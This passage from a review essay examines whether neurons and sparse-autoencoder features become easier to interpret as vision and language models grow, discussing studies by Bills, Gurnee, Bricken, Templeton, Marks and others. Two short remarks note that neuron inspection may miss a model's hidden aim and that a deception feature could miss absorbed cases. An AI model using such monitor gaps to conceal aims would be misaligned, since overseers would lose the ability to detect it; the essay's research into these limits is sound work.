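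*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* tested a similar idea and found no reliable relationship between the local contrast of a unit's activations and its clarity. Both results can be true, because this earlier study compared individual neurons within each network, while the later one compared averages across models, using extracted features and a task about location. Still, the two results make it unlikely that locality generally explains why some units are clear.

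The other property is coarse semantic alignment, or how closely a model's broad categories match people's. Most people would say that a buffalo is more like a spider than like grass, since both are animals. Models that agreed with such judgements tended to have clearer features, with correlations of about 0.85 on one dataset and weaker, non-significant ones on another. Agreement on fine distinctions, such as which two butterfly species look more alike, didn't predict clarity. This makes sense if people interpret an unfamiliar feature by looking for a category they already have. But six models are too few to separate the effects of locality and alignment, which may be correlated.

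### From single units to a whole network

All these tests measure the clarity of one part at a time, but a clear part may have no causal role. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* raises this objection against Network Dissection. Colin and colleagues partly address it by choosing features that matter to a classifier's decisions, but they don't ask participants to explain how those features combine to produce a decision.

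A sample of units also can't measure how much of a network people understand. The 84 units sampled in GoogLeNet are about 1% of the total, and an average score of 80% does not mean that people understand 80% of the network. The average also doesn't reflect how many units there are to explain.

The results don't transfer directly to language models either. The largest network in the 2023 study has 89 million parameters, while large language models have many billions. The tasks also rely on people's ability to compare nine photographs at a glance and point to a place in a tenth. A neuron in a language model may respond to a grammatical role or to a word the model is about to produce, and a reader has to work that out from passages of text that differ in many other ways.

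## Single neurons in language models of increasing size

It takes a person a long time to work out a neuron's meaning from passages of text, and GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, has 307,200 neurons. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4, a much larger model, for this task in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*.

They first ran GPT-2 XL, the subject model, on 50,000 passages and picked the 20 that most strongly activated a given neuron. An explainer model, GPT-4, was given these passages with the neuron's activation on each token and generated a short description, such as "days of the week". A simulator, also GPT-4, then used the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token of a test passage. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. It is 1 when they rise and fall in exact proportion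 and about 0 when they are unrelated.

Suppose a neuron's true activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 2 and 8. A simulator that predicts 0, 0, 1 and 4 scores 1, because the score depends on the pattern of activations and not their size. A simulator that predicts 0, 4, 0 and 4 scores about 0.46, because it correctly predicts activity on the fourth token, where the neuron is most active, but wrongly predicts activity on the second.

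*Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), describes a stricter test that Bills and colleagues also tried. They replaced the neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measured how much the subject model's output changed, relative to the effect of fixing the neuron at its average activation. This takes far more compute, so they mostly used the correlation, which tracked the stricter test reasonably well.

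Most scores were low, with an average of 0.147 in layer 10, for example. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, published under the same title, more than 1,000 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, but most of those neurons were not very interesting. Stronger explainers raised the average slowly, and GPT-4 still wrote worse explanations than people did. Larger simulators also did better but did not match people. A low score can therefore result from a weak explainer or simulator as well as from a neuron that is hard to explain.

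### Why scores fall in larger subject models

When Bills and colleagues tried to explain neurons in larger models, the explanation scores dropped sharply. OpenAI suggests that this may be because later layers are harder to explain, and scores did fall with depth inside GPT-2 XL. Atkinson and Feucht describe the same pattern in BERT, an older language model, citing other researchers who used a different scoring method and studied combinations of neurons.

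But depth explains the effect of size only if a neuron's score depends on how many layers come before it, rather than on its relative position in the network. Suppose scores start at 0.30 in the first layer and drop by 0.005 with each layer after that. A network with 12 layers would average about 0.27 and one with 48 layers about 0.18, although a neuron in layer 10 would score the same in both. If scores depended on relative position instead, so that neurons halfway up scored the same in every network, adding layers would leave the average unchanged.

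Two of the limitations OpenAI lists could also lower scores in larger models. A neuron may represent many distinct concepts, or a single concept that people have no words for. In either case, even a perfect explainer could not describe the neuron accurately in a short description.

Bills and colleagues also tested whether some combinations of neurons are easier to describe than single neurons. They started from random directions in layer 10, each a weighted combination of neurons, and adjusted the weights to make the simulator's predictions more accurate. The resulting directions had an average score of 0.718, higher than about 98.5% of neurons. GPT-4 could therefore describe some directions well in a layer where it described most neurons badly. The high scores don't show that the network uses these directions, because the procedure optimised the score itself.

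### Whether a high score means the description is right

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, checked 300 of the roughly 1,700 descriptions that scored at least 0.8. On average, a neuron fired on 64% of the words that fit its description, and the description covered only 50% of the words that made the neuron fire. For example, a neuron described as responding to days of the week fired on "Wednesday" in one test sentence but not on "Thursday" in another.

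The original test often misses such errors because it uses only ten passages, five that strongly excite the neuron and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is described as "years 2000 and 2001". If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random passages exposes the mistake is about 0.5%, so the description would almost certainly get a perfect score.

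Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affect the model's answers in the way their descriptions suggest. When GPT-2 XL reads "The year after 2023 is", researchers can overwrite a neuron's value with the one it has for "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron represents the year, the model should now answer 2001. They tested groups of neurons whose descriptions mentioned numbers, verbs, times or places. On most tasks, overwriting the neurons whose descriptions scored best worked no better than overwriting random ones. Overwriting neurons chosen because their activity tracked the concept worked much better, but it took hundreds of them, and the researchers found no single neuron that could change the answer on any task.

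This evidence all comes from one subject model, so it doesn't show whether descriptions become less accurate as models grow. It does mean the scores measure clarity poorly at any size. Better explainers would only partly fix this, because the test itself is also flawed. Explanations have at least become cheaper. EleutherAI, a research group, estimates that describing 1.5 million sparse autoencoder features from GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods.

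### Looking for the same concepts at seven sizes

Another approach is to start with a concept and look for the neurons that represent it. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) did this with sparse probes, linear classifiers restricted to a few neurons. If a probe can recognise French text from one neuron, that neuron is close to being a French detector. They tested more than 100 concepts in seven Pythia models, which share a design and training data and range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

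On average, the larger models represented a concept with fewer neurons, which supports the view that neurons become easier to understand with scale. But the effect of size varied by concept. Some concepts, such as facts about people, had dedicated neurons only in the larger models. The representations of parts of speech and compound words changed little with size, and for some of the simplest properties of text, the smallest models seemed to have the most concentrated representations.

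Gurnee and colleagues suggest that some concepts represented by one neuron in a small model are split among several neurons in a larger one. A small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a larger one might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and people shouting online. Each of these could be easier to interpret than the original neuron, but a probe for "all capitals" would need several of them. Using a fixed list of concepts can therefore make a larger model seem harder to understand when its neurons are only more specific.

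They found the strongest signs of superposition in the first quarter of the layers. "Social security", for example, activated several neurons that also responded to many unrelated phrases, but the sum of three of them separated it almost perfectly from other text. This seems to conflict with the scores of Bills and colleagues, which were highest in early layers. Early neurons may score well because the passages that most activate a neuron there often share a particular word, which makes them easy to describe. In the smallest Pythia model, 16 of the 20 passages that most activated one neuron contained German words beginning with "Schönhe", but the neuron also responded to "prime factors" and many other phrases.

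In the middle layers, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that seemed to have a single meaning, including some for French text and for code in the programming language Go. They stress that it is very hard to rule out rare second meanings. Setting one such neuron to zero in the smallest model raised the model's prediction error on French text by 8%, while doing the same to one in the largest model raised it by only 0.2%.

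The effect was 40 times smaller in a model with about 43 times as many neurons (524,000 instead of 12,000). The close match may be a coincidence, since only one neuron from each model was compared. Still, the comparison illustrates how a neuron in a large model can be as easy to describe as one in a small model but explain much less of what the model does.

### Neurons that recur in independently trained models

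Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, looked for "Rosetta neurons", which behave alike in separately trained models. This method needs neither a list of concepts nor an explainer. They gave two models of similar size the same text, about 10 million tokens, and calculated the correlation between every neuron in one and every neuron in the other. Because models can divide text into tokens differently, they compared activations over stretches of text whose boundaries both models shared. They counted two neurons as a match only if each was the other's closest counterpart.

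The language models came from four families (Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5) and had between about 100 million and 30 billion parameters. For vision, Dravid and colleagues matched image generators with models that interpret images, at sizes from 80 million to 5 billion parameters. In both cases, the number of recurring neurons *R* grew as a power of the total number of neurons *N*:

*R* = *c* × *N*^*α*

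The exponent *α* was between about 0.5 and 0.7. An exponent below 1 means that recurring neurons become more numerous but make up a smaller share of the network. The language models had from about 40,000 to 2 million neurons, a fiftyfold increase, which implies the following changes:

| Exponent | Growth in recurring neurons | Their share of all neurons, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 times | 14% |
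| 0.6 | 10 times | 21% |
| 0.7 | 15 times | 31% |

At an exponent of 0.6, recurring neurons grow about tenfold while their share falls to about a fifth of what it was.

A larger network has more neurons that could match by chance, which could explain some of the growth. To check, Dravid and colleagues applied the same procedure to untrained networks with random parameters. They found few matches and no consistent growth with size. In a second control, they shuffled one trained model's activations so that the two models' responses no longer corresponded to the same text, which left only 20 to 100 matches. The trend also held when they accepted looser matches and when they required a neuron to recur in three model families instead of two.

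Dravid and colleagues tested whether neurons that recur across networks are also easier to understand, since two networks could share a confusing neuron. For language models, they measured how concentrated each neuron's effect is on a few output tokens. This concentration rose with model size among recurring neurons and stayed close to zero among the rest. For vision models, they showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most activated each neuron and asked whether the images had a single coherent feature in common. The share of neurons that passed this test rose with model size among recurring neurons and fell among the rest.

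Both measures are indirect. The first captures a neuron's effect on the output, not what activates it, and the second relies on the examples that activate the neuron most strongly, which can hide other meanings. But both show the two groups diverging, which Dravid and colleagues call the neuron polarization effect. This effect might help explain why scale made so little difference in the vision studies that sampled units at random, since such samples contain few recurring neurons and their share shrinks as networks grow.

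Recurring neurons in larger Pythia models also responded more to code and mathematics and less to general prose. One recurring neuron in the 6.9-billion-parameter model picked out JavaScript from code in several languages almost perfectly, scoring 0.98 out of 1. A non-recurring neuron that also responded to JavaScript scored 0.09, barely better than the 0.06 expected from random selection. This comparison involves only one neuron of each kind, so it doesn't show how selective recurring neurons usually are.

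### Competition for clean neurons

Dravid and colleagues explain the power law with a model in which features compete for a limited supply of clean neurons. The model ranks features by how much they help reduce the network's errors and assumes that the feature at rank *r* has importance *w* proportional to *r*^(−*β*), with *β* greater than 1. Each feature also has an isolation score *s*, which compares its contribution to its best-matching neuron with that of everything else mixed into that neuron. A score of 2 means the feature contributes twice as much as the rest, and a score of 0 means it is strongly superposed with others.

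The model then assumes that training maximises

Σ *w*(*r*) × log(1 + *s*(*r*)), subject to Σ *s*(*r*) ≤ *κN*

where *κ* is a constant. The limit means that the total amount of isolation grows in proportion to the number of neurons. The logarithm means that separating a badly mixed feature helps more than further cleaning one that is already clear.

At the best allocation, a little more isolation must be worth the same for every feature that receives any. This makes *w*(*r*)/(1 + *s*(*r*)) the same for all of them, so

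*s*(*r*) = (*r*₀/*r*)^*β* − 1

up to a cutoff rank *r*₀, and zero beyond it. Summing these scores shows that the isolation needed grows roughly as *r*₀^*β*. The cutoff therefore grows as *N*^(1/*β*), and so does the number of features clean enough to recur.

An exponent of 0.6 corresponds to *β* = 5/3. Suppose the cutoff in a small network is rank 100 and a feature needs a score of 2 to recur. About 52 features qualify, and the one at rank 50 barely does, with a score of 2.2. With 50 times as many neurons, the cutoff moves to a little over 1,000 and about 530 features qualify. The feature at rank 50 now scores about 150, and the one at rank 500, which had no isolation in the small network, scores 2.3. The larger network therefore makes already clear features clearer and some less important ones clear for the first time.

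The model reproduces the pattern but doesn't predict the exponent, because a suitable *β* can produce any exponent below 1. It also assumes that features always outnumber neurons and that the number of features grows at least in proportion to the number of neurons. If the number of features had a limit, a large enough network could give each feature its own neuron.

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, offer indirect evidence that superposition persists. They distinguish weak superposition, in which a network represents only the most common features without overlap and ignores the rest, from strong superposition, in which it represents all features with some overlap. When many features share *m* dimensions, the typical squared overlap between two feature directions is about 1/*m*. Widening the space from 1,000 to 4,000 dimensions would therefore halve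 the typical overlap, from about 0.03 to 0.016.

Liu and colleagues examined OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, treating each token in the vocabulary as a feature. Each token has a direction in the output layer, and a model may have more than 50,000 tokens but at most a few thousand dimensions. The squared overlaps between these directions fell roughly as 1/*m*, where *m* is the number of dimensions, from which they conclude that these models are in strong superposition. This partly answers the question Elhage and colleagues left open. Superposition did not disappear in the larger models, but tokens interfered with each other less as the number of dimensions grew.

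Smaller overlap doesn't necessarily make neurons easier to interpret. A feature's direction can be almost at right angles to all the others and still involve hundreds of neurons, each of which also takes part in many other features. Liu and colleagues measured overlap in the output layer, not in these neurons, and the vocabulary does not grow to include the more abstract features a larger model may learn. They also note that models between 70 and 700 billion parameters seem to grow mainly by adding layers, which would add no dimensions and so would not reduce the overlap further.

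Their results also constrain the capacity model. Liu and colleagues found that token frequency falls as a power of rank, with an exponent close to 1. If feature importance fell at the same rate, *β* would be close to 1 and the number of recurring neurons would grow almost as fast as the network. The observed exponents require a *β* between about 1.4 and 2, so importance would have to fall considerably faster than token frequency. Measuring *β* independently would be a good test of the model.

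### Clearer neurons and lower coverage

Recurring neurons can become clearer as networks grow, even while the share of all neurons that are clear falls. Suppose a network has 40,000 neurons and 10% of them recur. If 60% of the recurring neurons and 10% of the others have one clear meaning, 6,000 neurons are clear, or 15%. If the number of recurring neurons grows as the total number of neurons to the power 0.6, a network with 2 million neurons has about 42,000 recurring neurons, or 2.1%. Even if 90% of these are clear and the others stay at 10%, the overall share of clear neurons falls to about 12%, although their number rises almost 40-fold.

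A mixture like this could make the average score that Bills and colleagues report fall as models grow, even while Gurnee and colleagues find more neurons dedicated to particular concepts.

The share of neurons that are clear can differ from the share of the computation they carry out, though. In the capacity model, the features that recur are the most important ones. In the earlier example with *β* = 5/3, the 52 qualifying features account for about 95% of the total importance, and the 530 in the larger network for about 99%. If the model were right, clear neurons would account for more of the total importance in larger networks, even while making up a smaller share of all neurons. But those percentages follow from the assumed ranking, and the experiments that overwrote or removed neurons are less encouraging. Huang and colleagues needed hundreds of neurons to change an answer in GPT-2 XL,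 and removing one neuron had a much smaller effect in the largest Pythia model than in the smallest.

Even if single neurons isolated most of a model's important features, examining them would do little to rule out a hidden aim. Learning a behaviour that rarely appears in training does little to reduce the average error, so under the capacity model it would have low importance and no single neuron would isolate it.

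## Features extracted by sparse autoencoders, and whether they grow more abstract

If a network spreads most of its features over many neurons, researchers can look for the features' directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which they train on the activations of one part of the subject model. Its dictionary is a list of directions, usually many more than there are neurons. For each activation *x*, the SAE calculates how strongly each direction is present and then rebuilds *x* as a weighted sum:

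*f* = ReLU(*W* × (*x* − *b*) + *c*)

*x̂* = *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Here *f*₁ is the strength of the first feature and *d*₁ is its direction, an arrow of length 1. Training adjusts the directions and the numbers in *W*, *b* and *c* to minimise

loss = |*x* − *x̂*|² + *λ* × (*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that grows with the total strength of the active features, and *λ* sets the penalty's weight.

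The clock-face example shows how the penalty favours an explanation with one active feature over one with three. The features for dogs, French and dates point to 12, 4 and 8 o'clock. Suppose the SAE has already learned these three arrows, with *b* and *c* at zero, and a text is in French at strength 2, so the activation is (1.73, −1). The SAE's readings are −1 for dogs, 2 for French and −1 for dates. The ReLU turns these into 0, 2 and 0, and twice the French arrow reconstructs (1.73, −1) exactly. With *λ* = 0.1, the loss is 0.2. Strengths of 1, 3 and 1 would reconstruct the same point, because the extra 1 on each arrow cancels out, but the loss would be 0.5.

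The penalty also tends to make a trained SAE's readings too low, because giving French a reading of 1.95 instead of 2 lowers the loss slightly, to 0.1975. The TopK variant avoids this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the *k* largest readings at full strength. With *k* = 1, the reading for French would be 2. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers commonly choose a *k* between 32 and 150.

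Neither version rewards a feature for making sense to people or for affecting what the model does next, so researchers have to check for both afterwards.

### From words in context to ideas across languages

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied sparse autoencoders to a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activations and studied one with 4,096 features most closely.

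One sparse autoencoder feature responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. No single neuron was equivalent, and the one whose activity tracked the feature's most closely responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

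To see whether such features were typical, one of the researchers rated the interpretability of features and neurons without knowing which were which. He saw examples from the whole range of activation, not just the top. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not form any hypothesis about it. The median feature scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

These features were clear but mostly not very abstract. Many responded to a particular token in a particular context, such as "the" in mathematical writing, and one large dictionary had over a hundred features for "the" alone. Bricken and colleagues found a few narrow features for people, but nothing that clearly matched the emotion neurons other researchers had reported in a larger model of images and text.

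In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders with 1, 4 and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. Some features responded to the same idea in several languages and in images. A feature that responds to both the word "bridge" and a picture of a bridge is more abstract than one that detects only the word.

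### A larger dictionary or a larger model

The two studies differ in much more than the size of the subject model:

| | Bricken and colleagues | Templeton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Subject model | One layer, 512 neurons | Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model |
| Place read | The neurons | The residual stream at the middle layer |
| Dictionary | Mainly 4,096 features | 1, 4 and 34 million features |
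| Typical examples | A script, or a word in a context | One idea across languages and images |

Depth alone could explain much of the contrast, because a one-layer model does little processing that could combine words into ideas before the layer where the SAE is applied.

The effect of dictionary size is easier to isolate, because researchers can train several dictionaries on the same model. Bricken and colleagues found that features become more specific as the dictionary grows, which they call feature splitting. Their 512-feature dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. The 4,096-feature dictionary had three. One fired mostly on letters, another mostly on digits, and the third on strings that encoded readable text. The 16,384-feature dictionary had many more base64 features.

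Feature splitting makes it unlikely that the abstraction in Sonnet is just a product of the larger dictionary. But a dictionary that is too small can hide abstraction. Bricken and colleagues' smallest dictionaries had many features that fired on every instance of a single token, apparently because the dictionaries were too small to represent the distinctions the model was making. Templeton and colleagues found that the rarer a concept was in the training data, the larger the dictionary they needed to find a feature for it. A small dictionary trained on Sonnet might therefore miss many abstract features that are rarely active.

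Some of Sonnet's abstract features did not depend on having a dictionary of 34 million features. Willison (2024), a software developer who wrote about the work, picked out a feature for sycophantic praise that came from the smallest of the three dictionaries, which had 1 million features. Even that dictionary was about eight times the size of the largest one used on the one-layer model.

Explanation scores also rise only slightly with dictionary size. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) had a language model describe each feature, then scored the description with two tests. In the detection test, a second copy of the model gets the description and identifies which of five passages activate the feature. In the fuzzing test, it gets passages with certain words highlighted and classifies whether the feature fires on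 those words. Guessing would be right about half the time.

| What the model described | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 131,000 features | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 16,000 features | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B, neurons | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 9B, random dictionary | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 262,000 features | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, neurons | 0.55 | 0.53 |

These are median scores, and the neuron rows include only the 32 most active neurons on each token. For Gemma, a dictionary eight times larger scored three or four points higher. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports consistent scores across dictionary sizes in a much smaller model, Pythia-70M.

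Even Gemma's small gain may not mean the features are clearer. Most features are active on less than 0.1% of text, so randomly chosen passages rarely include a near miss. A description that mentions only the word "the" could score well for a feature that fires on "the" in mathematics, because few of the other passages would be about mathematics. Paulo and colleagues expect this problem to grow as larger dictionaries produce more specific features.

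The table can't show an effect of model size either. The two models have nearly the same number of parameters but were trained differently, and their dictionaries differ in size and in who made them.

Paulo and colleagues found that scores for Gemma's extracted features were lowest in the earliest layers and then stayed about level. Scores for neurons in GPT-2 XL, by contrast, fell with depth. If the Gemma pattern holds in other models, adding layers should not by itself make extracted features harder to describe.

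Features might become harder to describe as models become more capable. Paulo and colleagues point out that describing when a feature fires means approximating all the computation leading up to it, which gets harder as models do more difficult things. Some features are easier to describe by their effects. For example, one feature in Gemma had no simple description in terms of its inputs, but activating it made the model produce words about reputation.

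### The share of features common to several languages

In the most direct comparison between model sizes, Anthropic compared Claude 3.5 Haiku with a smaller model. The researchers took paragraphs on many topics, had Claude translate them into French and Chinese, and recorded which features were active anywhere in each version. They extracted the features with cross-layer transcoders, close relatives of SAEs. For each pair of languages, they divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either. If 100 features are active in the English version, 100 in the French and 50 in both, the overlap is 50/150, or 33%. Because some features are active in almost any text, they also calculated the overlap between unrelated paragraphs as a baseline.

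The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as large in Haiku as in the smaller model. The difference was especially clear for English and Chinese and for French and Chinese, pairs that use different scripts. In both models, features near the input and output were mostly specific to one language, and shared features were concentrated in the middle layers.

The researchers also checked that Haiku uses the shared features. They asked it for the opposite of "small" in three languages, then suppressed the features for opposites and activated features for synonyms taken from an English prompt. The model gave a synonym in the appropriate language each time. But they had to activate the synonym features at about six times their natural strength, which suggests that the features they identified were only part of the mechanism. The shared features also had stronger direct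 connections to English words than to their counterparts in other languages.

This is good evidence that features were more language-independent in one larger model, but two models can't establish a trend. They may also differ in how much multilingual text they learned from. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) partly addresses this problem by comparing models retrained on different proportions of English and other languages. Shared representations formed even when no language dominated, so they do not depend on a model learning English first and translating everything into it. The result doesn't show how much sharing increases with size.

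### Well-scored features from networks that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs trained on Pythia models of a wide range of sizes with SAEs trained on random versions of the same models. They made some of these random versions, for example, by drawing every parameter from a normal distribution. In many settings, the two groups of SAEs had similar explanation and reconstruction scores.

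A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can find interpretable features even in a random network, which has no concepts. The network still receives real text and transforms the same word in a similar way each time. An SAE can therefore recover a feature that fires on the word "nature", and "the word nature" describes that feature perfectly.

Paulo and colleagues ran a different control, a random dictionary, in which they kept the trained model but randomised the SAE. Scores fell almost to chance. Together, the two controls suggest that these scores depend heavily on training the SAE but can depend very little on training the subject model. Scores that stayed high from the smallest Pythia to the largest would therefore not show that the larger models had learned clear concepts, let alone abstract ones.

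Bricken and colleagues had anticipated the objection and trained an SAE on a version of their one-layer transformer with shuffled parameters. Many of its features fired on single tokens, such as "file" or a full stop. Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable material, such as computer code, and the researchers found no sensible interpretation for them. They concluded that training gives a model's activations a richer structure than the text alone would. This is compatible with what Heap and colleagues found, because a dictionary of features that detect single words can get the same average score as one whose features represent ideas.

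The defenders have a better reply, based on how features affect the model's output. An SAE learns only from the activations at one place, not from what the rest of the model does with them. If switching on the Arabic feature also makes Arabic characters more likely, the SAE's training can't explain that consistency. Paulo and colleagues likewise found that, in Gemma, the effects of SAE features were easier to explain than those of random directions, particularly under strong interventions. Heap and colleagues don't reject SAEs. They consider the usual scores useful but insufficient, and ask researchers to include random networks as a routine baseline and to measure how abstract features are.

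### Absorption and unstable dictionaries

Large dictionaries can also make general features unreliable. Barez and colleagues describe a feature for words starting with S that fails to fire on "short" because a separate feature for "short" already represents the initial S. They call this feature absorption, and the sparsity penalty encourages it. Suppose the activation for "short" contains two perpendicular directions, each at strength 1, one for starting with S and one for the rest of the word. Two separate features would have a total strength of 2. A single feature pointing halfway between the two directions can reconstruct the same activation at a strength of 1.41, which lowers the penalty.

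Someone monitoring the S feature would then miss "short" without knowing it. A deception feature could likewise miss cases that a more specific feature had absorbed. Absorption might also make a large model look less abstract than it is. If the model has a general direction for an idea but the SAE assigns the most common cases to specific features, researchers will find a general feature with unexplained gaps.

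Bricken and colleagues are less worried about splitting. They conjecture that a model has an ideal set of features in tight clusters, and that a smaller dictionary summarizes each cluster. Someone could then start with the summary and use a larger dictionary to look more closely. Features can merge as well as split from one level to the next, so the levels don't form a neat tree. The number of features researchers find depends partly on the dictionary size they choose, so the 30 million features found in Claude 3 Sonnet are not a count of its concepts.

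Two SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different dictionaries. According to Barez and colleagues, often fewer than half of the features recur when researchers change only the random seed, which sets the starting values and the order of the data. Frequent, clear features are more likely to recur than rare ones. Classical mathematical results guarantee that the true directions can be recovered, but the guarantee holds only if those directions are nearly at right angles to each other, and the directions for the many related concepts in a language model probably aren't. Several dictionaries may therefore fit the activations about equally well.

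However, Bricken and colleagues trained two transformers from different seeds and an SAE on each. The median feature in one had a correlation of 0.72 with its closest match in the other, compared with 0.46 for neurons. The features were therefore more reproducible than the neurons, even though both the transformer and the SAE had changed. But these transformers had only one layer. Instability may be worse in large dictionaries, which contain more rare features. In Gemma, about 30% of the features in the 131,000-feature dictionary fired fewer than 200 times in 10 million tokens, compared with about 10% in the smaller dictionary.

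### What would count as more abstract

An explanation score doesn't measure how abstract a feature is, because a detector for a single word can score perfectly. The variety of texts a feature responds to doesn't measure abstraction either, since the Arabic feature responds to a huge variety of texts but may depend only on the characters.

A better definition is that an abstract feature follows the idea when the form changes. Take the passages on which a feature fires. Let *p* be the chance that it also fires when the same idea appears in another form, such as a translation or a picture, and let *q* be the chance that it fires when the same words express a different idea. Its abstraction could then be

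*A* = *p* − *q*

A detector for the English word "bank" would score close to −1, because it would not fire on translations but would fire on both river banks and investment banks. A feature that fires on everything would score 0, and one that fires only on the idea of a financial institution would score close to 1. Anthropic's comparison measures something like *p*, with unrelated text as the baseline, but it does not test whether a feature responds differently when the same words have different meanings.

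The feature should also have the same effect in each form, as the synonym features did in three languages. It should score higher than features from a random network of the same size. As with clear neurons, the number of abstract features can rise while their share falls, so researchers should report both.

To separate the effect of model size from that of dictionary size, researchers could train SAEs of several sizes, with several seeds each, at the same relative depth in every member of a model family. If measured abstractness, *A*, rises with model size at every dictionary size, the larger models have more abstract features. If it rises only when the dictionary grows along with the model, the change may come from the SAE.

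## Reading truth, place, time and world state from larger language models

A sparse autoencoder produces features and leaves researchers to work out what they mean. A linear probe works in the opposite order. Researchers choose a property, such as whether a sentence is true, label some examples, and look for a direction in the activations that predicts the labels. If *h* is the list of activations, the probe's prediction is

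*ŷ* = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*

Suppose a layer has two entries and the property is latitude. If the weights are 20 and 5 and *b* is zero, an activation of (2, 1.8) for "Paris" gives a prediction of 49 degrees, close to the true latitude. Training chooses weights that make the errors on the labelled examples small, and researchers then score the probe on held-out examples. For a yes-or-no property, a positive prediction counts as yes.

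A probe can score well on held-out data because of its own learning rather than what the model represents. To check for this, Barez and colleagues recommend a control task, in which researchers replace the real labels with random ones, such as a random label for each word that stays the same wherever the word recurs. If a probe gets 95% on the real labels and 60% on the random ones, its selectivity, the gap between the two scores, is 35 points. If it gets 93% on the random ones, it may have memorised a label for each word.

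The property may also be obvious from the text. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained separate predictors on the text alone, mostly on short strings of letters or words, and used their score as a floor. The probe's share of the remaining room is then

(probe score − floor) / (1 − floor)

Probes on Llama-2-Chat identified a user's age group 98% of the time, but so did a classifier given only the words of the conversation. The probes' accuracy therefore can't show whether the model represents age.

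### Decoding, use and generalisation

A high score shows that a property can be decoded, not that the model uses it. To test for use, researchers have to intervene. In amnesic probing, they remove the part of the activation that lies along the probe's direction:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*w* / |*w*|²) × *w*

Removing the direction *w* = (1, 0) from the activation *h* = (3, 1) leaves (0, 1). If the model then does worse at a task that depends on the property *w* is meant to represent, it was probably using that direction. If nothing changes, the model may have a second copy of the information elsewhere. Researchers can also add the direction to an activation and see whether the output shifts as expected.

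A probe can do well on new statements of the same form as its training data without generalising to other forms. One trained on statements like "Paris is in France" might only detect that a city and a country often appear together, and it would then get "Paris is not in France" wrong.

### True and false statements

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, ran all three kinds of test on Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They used simple statements about cities, Spanish words and numbers, and read the residual stream at the end of each sentence. Their mass-mean probe subtracts the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones.

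Statements comparing numbers show the clearest change with model size. In the 7B model, these statements clustered by surface details, such as whether they contained "eighty". In the 13B model, true and false statements separated, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than". In the 70B model, they separated along a common direction. Accordingly, a mass-mean probe trained on "larger than" and tested on "smaller than" was right 7% of the time in the 13B model and 55% in the 70B model, though 55% is barely better than guessing.

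The probe did much better when trained on both kinds of comparison, correctly classifying 97% of Spanish translations in both the 13B and 70B models. Garg found that text alone predicts the truth of the number statements 97–99% of the time, so a high score within those datasets shows little. But a text predictor trained on them got only 49% on the translations, so the probe's transfer is good evidence that it detects something more general than wording.

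Probes generalised better in the larger models on average across the test sets, but not in every case. For example, a mass-mean probe trained only on statements about cities was 75% accurate on negated versions of those statements in the 13B model and 37% accurate in the 70B model.

Marks and Tegmark then added each probe's direction to the activations of false statements and measured how far the model's answer moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". Suppose the probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE" averages −0.6 for false statements and 0.6 for true ones, a gap of 1.2. If the intervention raises the average for false statements to 0.3, it closes 0.9 of that gap, so the effect is 0.9/1.2, or 0.75. An effect of 1 means the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it does true ones.

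| Training data | Method | Effect in 13B | Effect in 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and their negations | Mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| Both number comparisons | Mass-mean | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| Both number comparisons | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Mass-mean | 0.70 | 0.68 |

Directions found with logistic regression, a standard way of fitting a yes-or-no probe, had larger effects in the larger model. The mass-mean direction for cities already had a strong effect in the 13B model, so some of the apparent gain from size depends on how researchers look for the direction.

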